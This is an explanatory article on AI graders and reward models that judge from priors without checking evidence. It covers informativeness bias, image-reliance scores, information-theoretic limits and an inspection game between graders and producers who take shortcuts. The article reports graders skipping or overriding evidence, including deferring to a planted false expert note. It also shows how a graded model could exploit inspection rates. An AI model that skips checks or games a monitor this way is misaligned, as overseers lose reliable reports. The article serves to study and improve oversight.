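# AI graders that judge from priors instead of inspecting the evidence

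## What it means to judge from priors

AI graders are models that score, rank or pass work, most often the work of other AI models. Research papers usually call them judges. Developers rely on them because AI systems produce more answers, summaries and code changes than people can read. A grader can check the work against evidence that would settle the matter, such as an image, a source document, a database or a test run. It can also judge the work by what it expects work of that kind to look like. Both methods often produce the same verdict, so the missing check is easy to overlook.

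*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a photograph shows a park bench and the question asks for the park's name. One answer declines to name the park because no name is visible. The other gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. Human annotators chose the first answer. A vision-language model (one that takes in pictures as well as text) chose the second, given the same picture and grading instructions. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the name could not be determined from the picture.

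So the grader had the picture and could read it, but the wrong answer contained more detail. Grading instructions of this type usually list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and a grader can judge all of these except accuracy from the text alone. Detail is a surface cue, a feature that a grader can see without checking whether the answer is correct. Zou and colleagues found that every model they measured tended to favour the more detailed answer, a tendency they call informativeness bias.

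### Graders and reward models

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic grading setup as a function, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$. Here $x$ is the artifact being evaluated, $C$ is the accompanying context, such as the question, a scoring rubric, a reference answer or some example verdicts, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Any information the grader uses about the case must come from its training, $x$ or $C$, unless it also has tools to fetch more.

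The verdict takes one of a few forms. A pairwise grader picks the better of two answers, as in the park-bench case, and has to name a winner even when both are wrong. A pointwise grader gives each answer its own score, and a threshold can turn that score into a pass or a fail. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is now retiring, describes a pointwise model grader that returns a number within a set range. The developer chooses the passing mark.

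Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, uses "grader" more broadly to include programs and people. Models and people bring expectations to the work they grade, while a program that runs a test suite only records whether the tests pass. Anthropic recommends programs where possible and models where necessary, which in practice leaves models to grade the open-ended work that no program can check, where a skipped check is also hardest to spot.

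A reward model is a grader whose scores are used to train another model or to choose among its answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define it as a function from a problem, a chain of reasoning steps and optional context to a number. A reference answer or source material would go in the context, which is optional. Some reward models output only the number, while others write a critique first and derive the number from it. Some score a whole solution and others score each step.

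A common way to train a reward model uses pairs of answers in which annotators have marked one as better. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(p,\tau^{+}) - R(p,\tau^{-})\big),$$

where $p$ is the problem, $\tau^{+}$ the preferred answer, $\tau^{-}$ the rejected one, $R$ the score and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens. It does not depend on where the gap comes from. If the better answers in the training pairs also tend to be the longer ones, a model that has learned to score length can do well on this measure without having learned much about correctness.

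AI developers now use both kinds of grader at several stages. Graders decide which model ranks higher on a benchmark. They supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that adjusts a model to earn higher scores, and they filter machine-written examples before those go into a training set. Safety testing relies on them especially heavily because there is seldom an answer key for whether a request is harmful. Graders also monitor AI agents by reading logs for signs of failure or misconduct. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check, and many of those methods use one model to check another. In that last setting, nobody overseeing the grader has the time or expertise to notice that it never inspected the evidence.

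### When a prior is an error

A prior is what the grader expects before it looks at the evidence for the case at hand. Evidence is whatever can settle whether the artifact is right. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how the two should combine, is easiest to use in its odds form:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid e)}{P(\text{bad}\mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(e\mid \text{good})}{P(e\mid \text{bad})}$$

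The left side is the odds that the work is good after the grader has seen the evidence $e$. The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of this evidence if the work is good divided by its probability if the work is bad. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds.

A grader can start from the same prior and reach opposite verdicts, depending on the evidence. Suppose a coding agent's patches work nine times out of ten, so the prior odds are 9 to 1, and the grader runs the tests. A working patch fails them 2% of the time, because some tests are flaky, and a broken patch fails them 80% of the time. A failed run then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.80, or 1/40, which lowers the odds to 9/40, or about an 18% chance that the patch works. A passing run has a ratio of 0.98/0.20, or 4.9, which raises the odds to about 44 to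 1.

It is reasonable for a grader to start with odds of 9 to 1 that the patch works. A grader that ignored the prior would do worse, particularly where the evidence is weak. If a failed run had a likelihood ratio of only 1/3, the odds would still be 3 to 1 in the patch's favour, and "probably works" would still be the right conclusion. Only a ratio below 1/9 would make the patch more likely not to work. A grader that keeps its verdict after seeing contrary evidence is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

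Relying on the prior is an error when the evidence is strong enough to reverse the verdict but the grader would give the same verdict whatever the evidence showed. The grader is then behaving as if the likelihood ratio were always 1. Changing the evidence can test for this. If the photograph of the bench is replaced with one in which the bench does carry the name, the correct choice switches to the other answer. A grader that picks the named park in both cases is right about the second photograph, but it hasn't based either verdict on the evidence.

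*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) applies this way of thinking to 13 models that label requests as safe or unsafe, treating each verdict as an implicit Bayesian update. Some of the models' behaviour matched what Bayes' rule prescribes. Explanations of slang and events too recent for the models' training improved their F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06 on average, and irrelevant explanations made little difference.

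AI graders changed too few of their verdicts when Alloula and colleagues changed the safety policy. One version declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe; another declared any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a neutral one. On a multilingual set of requests, the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts, but following the new policies meant changing more than 15%. A policy is a rule rather than an observation, so it isn't evidence in the narrowest sense, but it determines the correct verdict just as firmly. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because the graders' responsiveness more than doubled when the researchers presented the same policies as a sorting task with classes "1" and "2" and left out the word "safety".

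Priors can also come from the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) examines a grader that sees a few example verdicts before it starts. When most of the examples were acceptances, the grader accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, which was 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. When the examples were equally skewed towards rejection, it stayed within 1.5 points of that consensus. If the grader had been treating the examples as a base rate, the rejections should have shifted its verdicts too. The accepting examples seem instead to have triggered an existing tendency to approve.

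### Ninety good submissions in a hundred

A grader that judges from its prior can appear very accurate if the prior matches the test set. If 90 of 100 submissions are good, a grader that passes everything is 90% accurate but finds none of the 10 bad ones. A grader that inspects the work might catch 8 of the 10 bad submissions and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 good ones, for a slightly lower accuracy of 89%.

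| | Passes everything | Inspects the work |
|---|---|---|
| Bad submissions flagged | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good submissions left alone | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The grader that never looked scores one point higher on plain accuracy. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) uses balanced accuracy for much of its work on graders. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of bad work that a grader flags and the share of good work that it passes. A grader that passes everything scores (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5, which is chance. Random guessing gives the same score, because a grader that passes a random fraction $q$ of submissions passes $q$ of the good work and flags $1-q$ of the bad, and the mean is 0.5 whatever $q$ is.

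*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper that argues for the measure, notes that lopsided test sets are frequent in safety evaluation, where a classifier can score well just by predicting the majority class. OpenAI similarly warns developers that if one label dominates the training data, the model will learn to guess it.

Some real graders come close to passing everything. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models that check feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The graders recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their balanced accuracy would therefore be no more than 0.625 even if they had recognised all the valid feedback. On a set made up mostly of valid feedback, the same graders would have had high overall accuracy.

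Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to missed defects and false alarms, but someone screening medical advice or security patches may well care far more about missed defects. A score above 0.5 also doesn't prove that the grader consulted the evidence, because surface cues and general knowledge sometimes lead to the right verdict.

### Three ways to miss the evidence

Anthropic describes a flight-booking agent that ends its work by announcing that the flight is booked. The announcement is a claim, and the evidence for or against it is in the airline's database. Suppose the database contains no reservation, but a grader passes the agent anyway. The grader may have received only the conversation, it may have had access to the database but not checked it, or it may have queried the database, found no reservation and disregarded that evidence. The verdict is the same in all three cases, but the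 fixes differ. Database access would help the first grader but not the third, which had already found that there was no reservation.

Kumar and colleagues give a clear example of a grader that wasn't shown the evidence. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. In three separate runs, a grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it. Once the grader also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The assistant was wrong to decline here, unlike in the park bench example, but the wording of the two replies doesn't show which one is correct. A grader that sees only the reply has to rely on a general view of cautious answers. Across three graders on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims paired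 with source documents, balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

A grader that lacks evidence should withhold its verdict, and Anthropic advises developers to let a model grader return "Unknown". Not every system supports this. The scoring service that OpenAI documents counts any non-numeric output as 0, so a grader that replied "Unknown" would in effect give the lowest mark on a scale from 0 to 1.

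A grader's failure to inspect available evidence is easiest to establish when the grader has tools, because the log shows what it opened. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, ran such graders with and without a misleading note about the work. They use the term under-investigation for runs in which the grader searched less than it had without the note and stopped at the first sign that agreed with the note. Clinicians call a similar failure premature closure. Pictures leave no such log, because the image enters the model together with the text. The park-bench grader evidently could read the photograph, but its correct answer came from a separate run, so it is unclear whether it ignored the photograph while grading or gave it too little weight.

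Another case from Brown and colleagues shows overriding more plainly. An agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. A grader with query access confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. The researchers then added one false sentence, stating that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found some requirements unmet. The grader again confirmed all 200 rows, but this time it deferred to the supposed expert, scored the run 0.70 and failed it. A grader with no other evidence would be right to give an expert's report weight, but this one had counted the rows itself.

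Graders also overrule evidence when they have no outside opinion to defer to. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), graders listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. In most cases where a grader chose one side despite mixed evidence, it had listed the counterevidence in the same exchange, so failure to notice that evidence can't explain those verdicts. The researchers had asked for the lists, so the result doesn't show how graders behave without that instruction.

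## What theory says about grading without looking

The flight-booking agent's announcement reads the same whether or not the airline holds a reservation, so a grader that sees only the announcement can't tell the two situations apart. Whichever verdict it gives is wrong in one of them. Its balanced accuracy on the pair is therefore 0.5, the same as random guessing, however capable the grader is. A better model may estimate more accurately which situation is more common and favor the matching verdict, which improves plain accuracy but not balanced accuracy.

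### The information limit

Information theory has a general form of this limit, the data-processing inequality. Let $A$ be the correct verdict, $X$ everything the grader receives about the case, and $V$ the verdict it gives. If $V$ depends on $A$ only through $X$, the three form a chain $A \to X \to V$, and

$$I(A;V) \le I(A;X).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The verdict can't carry more information about the right answer than the grader's input $X$ did. Longer reasoning, a second pass and a vote among several copies of the model only process $X$, so none of them raises $I(A;X)$. In the booking example $X$ is identical in both situations, so $I(A;X)=0$ and the verdict is statistically independent of the right answer. A database query helps because it adds information to $X$.

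The ceiling set by the inequality is sometimes high. A grader that knows arithmetic can find a wrong sum in an answer without seeing any other document. Kumar and colleagues, who build on the inequality, treat such general knowledge as a partial and unreliable second channel to the facts. General knowledge helps little with facts that change from case to case, such as whether a particular customer has a seat on a particular flight.

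### Which differences a grader can afford to lose

No grader needs to know everything about a case. W. Ross Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms keep themselves under control. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) advised observers of very large systems to settle for partial knowledge that is enough for their purpose. He described simplification as merging states, or no longer distinguishing between them.

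Suppose the airline may hold the right booking, hold one for the wrong date, have refused the booking, or never have received a request. To grade the claim that the flight is booked as requested, a grader has to distinguish the right booking from the other three states. A summary that shows only whether a booking exists isn't enough, because it is the same for the right booking and the wrong date, and no further processing of it can separate them. Ashby made the same point abstractly, with four states and the same two ways of merging them.

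Kumar and colleagues turn this idea into a condition on what a grader must receive. Let $w$ be the situation, $y$ an output, and $a(y,w)$ whether that output is acceptable in that situation. Let $h$ be the map from situations to whatever version of them reaches the grader. The map is adequate when

$$h(w)=h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y,w)=a(y,w') \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Situations may be merged, in other words, only if every output would get the same verdict in both.

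The condition is strict because it must hold for every output. If the agent can only announce success, the three failed states can share one description. If it can also report that no booking exists, that report is true after a refusal and false when there is a booking for the wrong date, so those two states need separate descriptions. If it can blame the airline, the grader also needs information about whether the airline ever received a request. A grader that already has the output needs less information, because only the distinctions relevant to that output matter. In Kumar and colleagues' measurements, about a tenth of the source text supplied almost all the useful information.

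Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies a similar test to the logs of AI agents: one can answer a factual question from a log only if the log's contents determine the answer. In one scenario, one agent reads confidential deal documents and another messages a trading desk, and both have permission to do so. A log of permitted actions looks the same whether or not confidential information passed from one agent to the other. Finding out whether it did requires a record of where the message's contents came from. Janssen presents the test as a necessary condition only, since a log can contain all the right fields and still be false or incomplete.

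### Sensing the error or sensing its cause

Ashby's wider theory concerns regulators, mechanisms that keep some quantity within acceptable bounds. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, distinguish regulators that sense only the error from regulators that sense its cause. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. The skin senses cold air earlier. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the nervous system has responded to the cause.

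Kumar and colleagues classify a grader that sees only the output as error-controlled, and one that also sees the source material as cause-controlled. An error-controlled regulator can never be perfect, because it needs errors to respond to, and the better it works, the less error it has to respond to. A cause-controlled regulator doesn't have this built-in limit.

The comparison makes a grader that sees only the output look better than it is. The cow's brain registers a real drop in temperature, but nothing in the booking agent's announcement shows that the reservation is missing, so such a grader may have no error signal at all. The comparison also holds only if somebody acts on the verdicts. Kumar and colleagues apply the term "regulator" to graders whose reports lead to action, and Janssen likewise excludes purely retrospective evaluators from Conant and Ashby's theorem.

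### What the Conant–Ashby theorem shows

Conant and Ashby summarised their theorem in the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but their proof supports a narrower claim. If the title's claim held for graders, a good grader would have to contain a model of the case it judges.

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same few outcomes keep occurring. They suppose that a regulator has achieved the lowest possible entropy, yet its responses to some state of the system vary and lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is more common overall would then lower the entropy further, which contradicts the assumption that it was already at its minimum. All the responses the regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one and drop the rest. The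 result is a function from system states to responses, $h: S \to R$, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

Several later authors reject that label. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note that the function could be constant, giving the same action in every state. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object to the word "every" because the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, a restriction that Conant and Ashby acknowledged in their comments on the proof. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) does not apply the theorem to neural networks because the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

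Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the theorem's original proof assumes perfect information, because it lets the regulator respond directly to the state of the system. This flaw matters most for graders because a grader without the evidence lacks that information, and the theorem can't show how much worse its grades will be as a result.

The replacements need stronger conditions or a weaker idea of a model. Wentworth's regulator receives information in two stages, has to store as little as possible in between, and may face many different decisions later. It must then store the equivalent of a full set of Bayesian probabilities for the state of the system. Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover an approximate model of the environment from the policy of an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals, but that an agent concerned only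 with immediate outcomes can behave optimally without such a model. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having and updating beliefs, though those beliefs may be trivial. A grader that answers one fixed question about each item meets neither Wentworth's conditions nor those for the multi-step result, so these theorems don't imply that it must build a detailed model of the case.

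The adequacy condition holds however this dispute is resolved. It follows from the fact that a grader can't respond to a difference it has no information about, and it doesn't depend on any theorem about regulators.

The theory has a poorer record of predicting amounts. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable claims before running their experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Every attempt to predict results for individual items from an information-theoretic quantity failed or found nothing. Four of these predictions required rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.30, and the observed values lay between −0.10 and 0.02. Most of the predictions that held were qualitative, such as the prediction that graders that see the source do better than graders that don't. The theory can identify a missing piece of evidence that a verdict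 depends on, but so far it hasn't predicted how much the missing evidence will reduce accuracy on a given item.

### When looking costs more than it saves

So far the grader has lacked the evidence. A grader that could open the database may still leave it closed, and a simple cost calculation shows when that would be sensible. Let $q$ be the share of submissions with a defect, $L$ the loss from each defect that gets through, $c$ the cost of an inspection, and $m$ the share of defects that the grader misses even when it inspects. Passing everything unseen costs $qL$ per submission on average. Inspecting costs $c + qmL$. Inspection pays only if

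$$q(1-m)L > c.$$

With $L=100$, $c=2$ and $m=0.2$, the threshold is $q = 2/(0.8 \times 100)$, or 2.5%. If 1% of submissions are defective, the expected loss per submission is 1 if the grader passes every submission unseen and 2.2 if it inspects every one. If 10% are defective, the expected losses are 10 and 4.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which make inspection less worthwhile. If the grader wrongly flags a tenth of good submissions, and each false alarm carries a penalty of 10, the threshold rises to about 3.7%.

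Skipping the inspection can therefore be the right policy, but only if the grader's estimates of $q$ and $L$ are roughly correct. A grader that estimates the defect rate at 1% when it is actually 10% will skip inspections and lose an extra 6 per submission. It will also have trouble discovering the mistake, because it skips the inspections that would show defects had become more common.

The loss may also fall on someone other than the grader. A developer who loses 100 from each missed defect wants the grader to inspect whenever the defect rate is above 2.5%. If training penalises a miss by only 20 and deducts the same 2 for an inspection, the policy that scores best inspects only above 12.5%. Between those two rates, training rewards the grader for skipping checks the developer wants. This trade-off doesn't apply to some graders, such as a reward model that has learned from preference data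 to score responses by their length.

### When the graded party adapts

The threshold treats the defect rate as fixed. That is reasonable for a benchmark of finished answers, but a model in training changes in response to its scores. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which one player chooses whether to inspect and the other chooses whether to comply.

In a two-by-two version, a producer either works carefully or takes a shortcut that leaves a defect. The shortcut saves the producer $b=4$ in effort, but the producer loses $P=20$ if caught. The grader's numbers are unchanged, so an inspection catches a shortcut 80% of the time. Each cell gives the grader's average payoff first and then the producer's.

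| | Careful work | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Pass unseen | 0, 0 | −100, 4 |
| Inspect | −2, 0 | −22, −12 |

No pair of fixed choices by the grader and the producer is stable. If the grader never inspects, the producer does best by always taking the shortcut. The grader then loses 100 each time and would do better to inspect. But if the grader always inspects, the producer works carefully, and the grader would do better to stop because the inspections are wasted.

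The stable outcome, called a mixed equilibrium, has both players randomising. The producer must take shortcuts just often enough that the grader gains nothing by switching between inspecting and passing:

$$qL = c + qmL \quad\Rightarrow\quad q^{*} = \frac{c}{(1-m)L} = 2.5\%.$$

The grader must inspect a share $p$ of submissions that makes the shortcut worth exactly as much to the producer as careful work:

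$$b - p(1-m)P = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^{*} = \frac{b}{(1-m)P} = 25\%.$$

The equilibrium defect rate equals the earlier inspection threshold, which doesn't depend on the penalty $P$. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate to 12.5% but leaves the defect rate at 2.5%. Halving the cost of an inspection lowers the defect rate to 1.25%.

A grader does better still if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance and the producer knows about it. If the rate is slightly above 25%, careful work is the producer's best choice. The grader then loses about 0.5 per submission to inspections, compared with an average loss of 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium. Game theorists call this advantage inspector leadership. It gives developers a reason to set a fixed inspection rate in the grading system instead of letting the grader decide each time whether to inspect.

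These results describe players who calculate their best responses, but people follow such models only loosely. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved laboratory participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether they had complied before. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, and a simple model of bounded rationality accounted for the difference.

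Theory can't show how real AI graders behave; that takes experiments. A grader may leave a file unopened because opening it takes effort, or because it picked up the habit in training for reasons unrelated to effort. We also can't learn from the information limit how often graders meet cases that their input doesn't settle, or which way they lean in those cases.

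## Taking away the image

Researchers can measure how much a grader depends on a picture by removing it. They give the grader the picture, a question about it, and two candidate answers, record which answer it picks, and then repeat the request without the picture. If the grader was relying on the picture, its accuracy should drop sharply without it.

Zou and colleagues ran this comparison on six vision-language models and called the drop the image reliance score:

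$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the grader picks the answer that human annotators preferred. The pairs came from two benchmarks. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs, on tasks such as captioning, mathematics and reading text in pictures. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 and is harder because it includes only examples that several small models had failed.

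| Grader | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | IRS | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 1.0 | 61.1 | 57.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 53.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 2.9 | 44.8 | 42.6 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 2.5 |
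| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | −0.1 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 1.9 |

The scores ran from about −1 to 4 points. Without the picture, GPT-4o still agreed with the annotators on 65.5% of the pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge. Seeing the picture raised its agreement by one point out of a possible 34.5. Two of the LLaVA models did slightly better on that benchmark without the picture. All six models are old by now. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025.

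Models that answer questions themselves seem to need the evidence more than graders do. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026), a paper on audio questions, divides a model's accuracy without the evidence by its accuracy with it. GPT-4o's ratio as a grader on MLLM-as-a-Judge is 0.99. In *GlobeAudio* (2026), Qwen3-Omni-Flash answered questions about recordings, and removing the recordings cut its accuracy by 25 points to 47%, a ratio of about 0.65. The comparison is rough because the models and media differ. One plausible reason for the gap is that a grader sees two finished answers, and their wording offers cues that a bare question doesn't.

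### A preference for detail

Zou and colleagues traced the low scores to the same preference for detail that misled the park-bench grader. They count an answer as more informative the more explanations, facts, context or examples it adds to a minimal reply.

GPT-4o labeled the pairs using the question and both answers, without the picture. Its instructions were to choose the better answer on helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and to disregard correctness. Human annotators did the same task on 100 pairs from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.82 and 0.88.

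The labels divide each benchmark in two. In one group the annotators preferred the more informative answer, so a grader that goes by detail gets the pair right. In the other group they preferred the less informative answer, usually because the detailed one contained a mistake. Informativeness bias is the difference in accuracy between the groups:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative answer right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative answer wrong}}$$

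The table below gives the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The last column averages the two accuracies to give the overall accuracy a grader would have if both kinds of pair were equally common.

| Grader | More informative answer right | More informative answer wrong | IB | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 56.9 |
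| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 59.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 53.9 |

LLaVA-1.6-34B had a bias of about 60 points on both benchmarks, and GPT-4o and Llama also exceeded 50 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash was lower, at 31.6 points on VL-RewardBench.

By the figures in its row, GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in 85.3% of pairs when that answer was right and in 73.7% when it was wrong, a difference of 11.6 points.

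Phi-4-multimodal had the smallest informativeness bias, but a small bias doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since choosing at random would give a bias of zero. It chose the more informative answer 68.6% of the time when that answer was right and 60.9% when it was wrong, so the same arithmetic gives a difference of only about 8 points. It favored detail less than GPT-4o did, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

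### How the mix of pairs sets the score

GPT-4o's overall accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge depends on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark contains. The more informative answer is wrong in 32% of them, so

$$0.68 \times 85.3 + 0.32 \times 26.3 \approx 66.4.$$

If it were wrong in half of them, the same grader with the same habits would score

$$0.5 \times 85.3 + 0.5 \times 26.3 = 55.8.$$

Zou and colleagues checked this by discarding pairs until the two kinds were equally common. The graders' accuracy fell to around 55%, only a little better than guessing.

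A rule that always picked the more informative answer would be right in 68% of the original pairs. The best of the eight models Zou and colleagues tested as ordinary graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.6%. On the balanced set, the rule would score 50%. The headline accuracy mostly reflects how the benchmark's pairs happen to divide, just as a grader that passes everything scores well when most submissions are good.

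The mix of pairs depends on which models are being compared. The fuller answer will be wrong in many pairs when a developer compares a careful model with one that invents details, but in few when both models are reliable. Accuracy measured separately on these pairs and on the rest therefore carries over between settings better than overall accuracy does, although it will also change with the difficulty of the pairs.

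### Length and informativeness

AI graders are known to prefer long answers, and informative answers tend to be long. Zou and colleagues therefore measured length bias in the same way, as accuracy where the annotators preferred the longer answer minus accuracy where they preferred the shorter one. Length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o, 26.7 for Llama and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Informativeness bias was at least 26 points higher for all three models.

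The researchers then tried to control for length. GPT-4o lengthened the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding its content, with instructions to add no new information, and the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths were then within five words of each other. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama, from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini. Across both benchmarks, the remaining bias ranged from 26.0 to 45.5 points.

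So length accounts for some of the bias but not most of it. The remaining figure may be a little too high, because the shorter answer, which gets padded, is usually the less informative one, and a grader might mark it down for repeating itself. Zou and colleagues also call informativeness the root cause of length bias, but showing this would require an experiment that varies length while holding informativeness equal.

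### What a one-point gap can hide

An image reliance score is the number of verdicts that become right when the grader sees the image, minus the number that become wrong. Suppose that, in a set of 100, adding the image turns 10 wrong verdicts right and 9 right verdicts wrong. The score is 1, although 19 verdicts changed. A grader that changed only one verdict, from wrong to right, would also score 1. Only comparing each verdict with and without the image can distinguish the two graders.

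Another of Zou and colleagues' results suggests that some cancelling does occur. Removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. By definition, this increase equals the image reliance score on misleading pairs, where the more informative answer is wrong, minus the score on pairs where it is right. For a grader with an overall image reliance score of 1 on a benchmark with 32% misleading pairs, an increase of 18.6 would mean that the image raises accuracy by 13.6 points on the misleading pairs and lowers it by 5 points on the rest. The image would affect this grader's choices considerably, mostly by making it less likely to choose the more informative answer, including in some cases where that answer is correct. Zou and colleagues call their graders "nearly blind", but that description would be too strong for this one.

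A low score may also be harmless. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, gave Gemini 3 Flash either a recording of speech or only a transcript with some details about the speaker. Gemini named the language correctly every time in both conditions, because the transcript was enough to identify it. Asked to choose the speaker's emotion from eight options, it was right for 47% of the recordings and 13% of the transcripts, and 13% is about chance. A drop in accuracy can show reliance on the evidence only when the text doesn't already answer the question.

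Sampling error also matters on VL-RewardBench, the smaller benchmark. If removing the picture changes a fifth of the verdicts, the standard error of the score is about 1.3 points, so a score of 2 is hard to distinguish from zero.

Informativeness bias treats the human labels as correct, so random labelling mistakes can create the appearance of bias. Suppose the more informative answer is really better in 70 of 100 pairs, and annotators mislabel a tenth of those 70 and a tenth of the other 30. Seven of the 70 are then labelled as losses for the more informative answer, and three of the 30 as wins. A perfect grader would agree with the labels on 63 of the 66 pairs labelled as wins (95%) and 27 of the 34 labelled as losses (79%), so its measured bias would be 16 points.

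Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in the labels. In one pair, annotators had preferred an answer with a count of 27 flags for a photograph that clearly showed far more. The researchers corrected these errors by hand before the evaluation, which should reduce the problem, though it means some of the "human" preferences are now the researchers' own. In any case, labelling mistakes at that rate could explain only a fraction of a 59-point bias.

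The two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty, but greater difficulty would only pull an unbiased grader's accuracy down towards 50%. All five models in the table scored below 40% on the pairs where the more informative answer was wrong. A grader has to prefer the wrong answer systematically to do that much worse than guessing.

There is less evidence that graders choose the wrong answer even when they can identify the right one. Zou and colleagues give examples, such as the park bench, but don't report how often this happens, so it isn't clear how many of the bad verdicts come from ignoring the picture and how many from misreading it.

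### Reward models that learn to do without the picture

The graders in these experiments were general-purpose models following a prompt. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead studied reward models they had trained specifically to score answers about pictures. They built the reward models from InternVL2-8B, a 2024 vision-language model, using three sets of preference pairs. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V chose the preferred answers. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes. The rejected answers in POVID were good answers with false details inserted.

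The reward models were right 91.4% of the time on average when tested on new pairs from the dataset they had trained on. When Li and colleagues retrained and retested them without any pictures, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. When they kept the pictures in training and removed them just for the test, accuracy fell by 2.8 points. On POVID, a reward model trained and tested without pictures was right 99.5% of the time.

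The weakness appeared on datasets the models hadn't trained on, where average accuracy dropped from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID but 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

A model can learn to ignore the image because of how these datasets were made. Training rewards any clue that separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The false details inserted into POVID answers are often descriptions that the question didn't ask for, so a model can identify the rejected answer by its irrelevant description without checking whether the description is true. Length is another clue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs but 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. A model that learned from POVID to prefer the shorter answer would be wrong on most RLHF-V pairs, which may partly explain the 47.8%.

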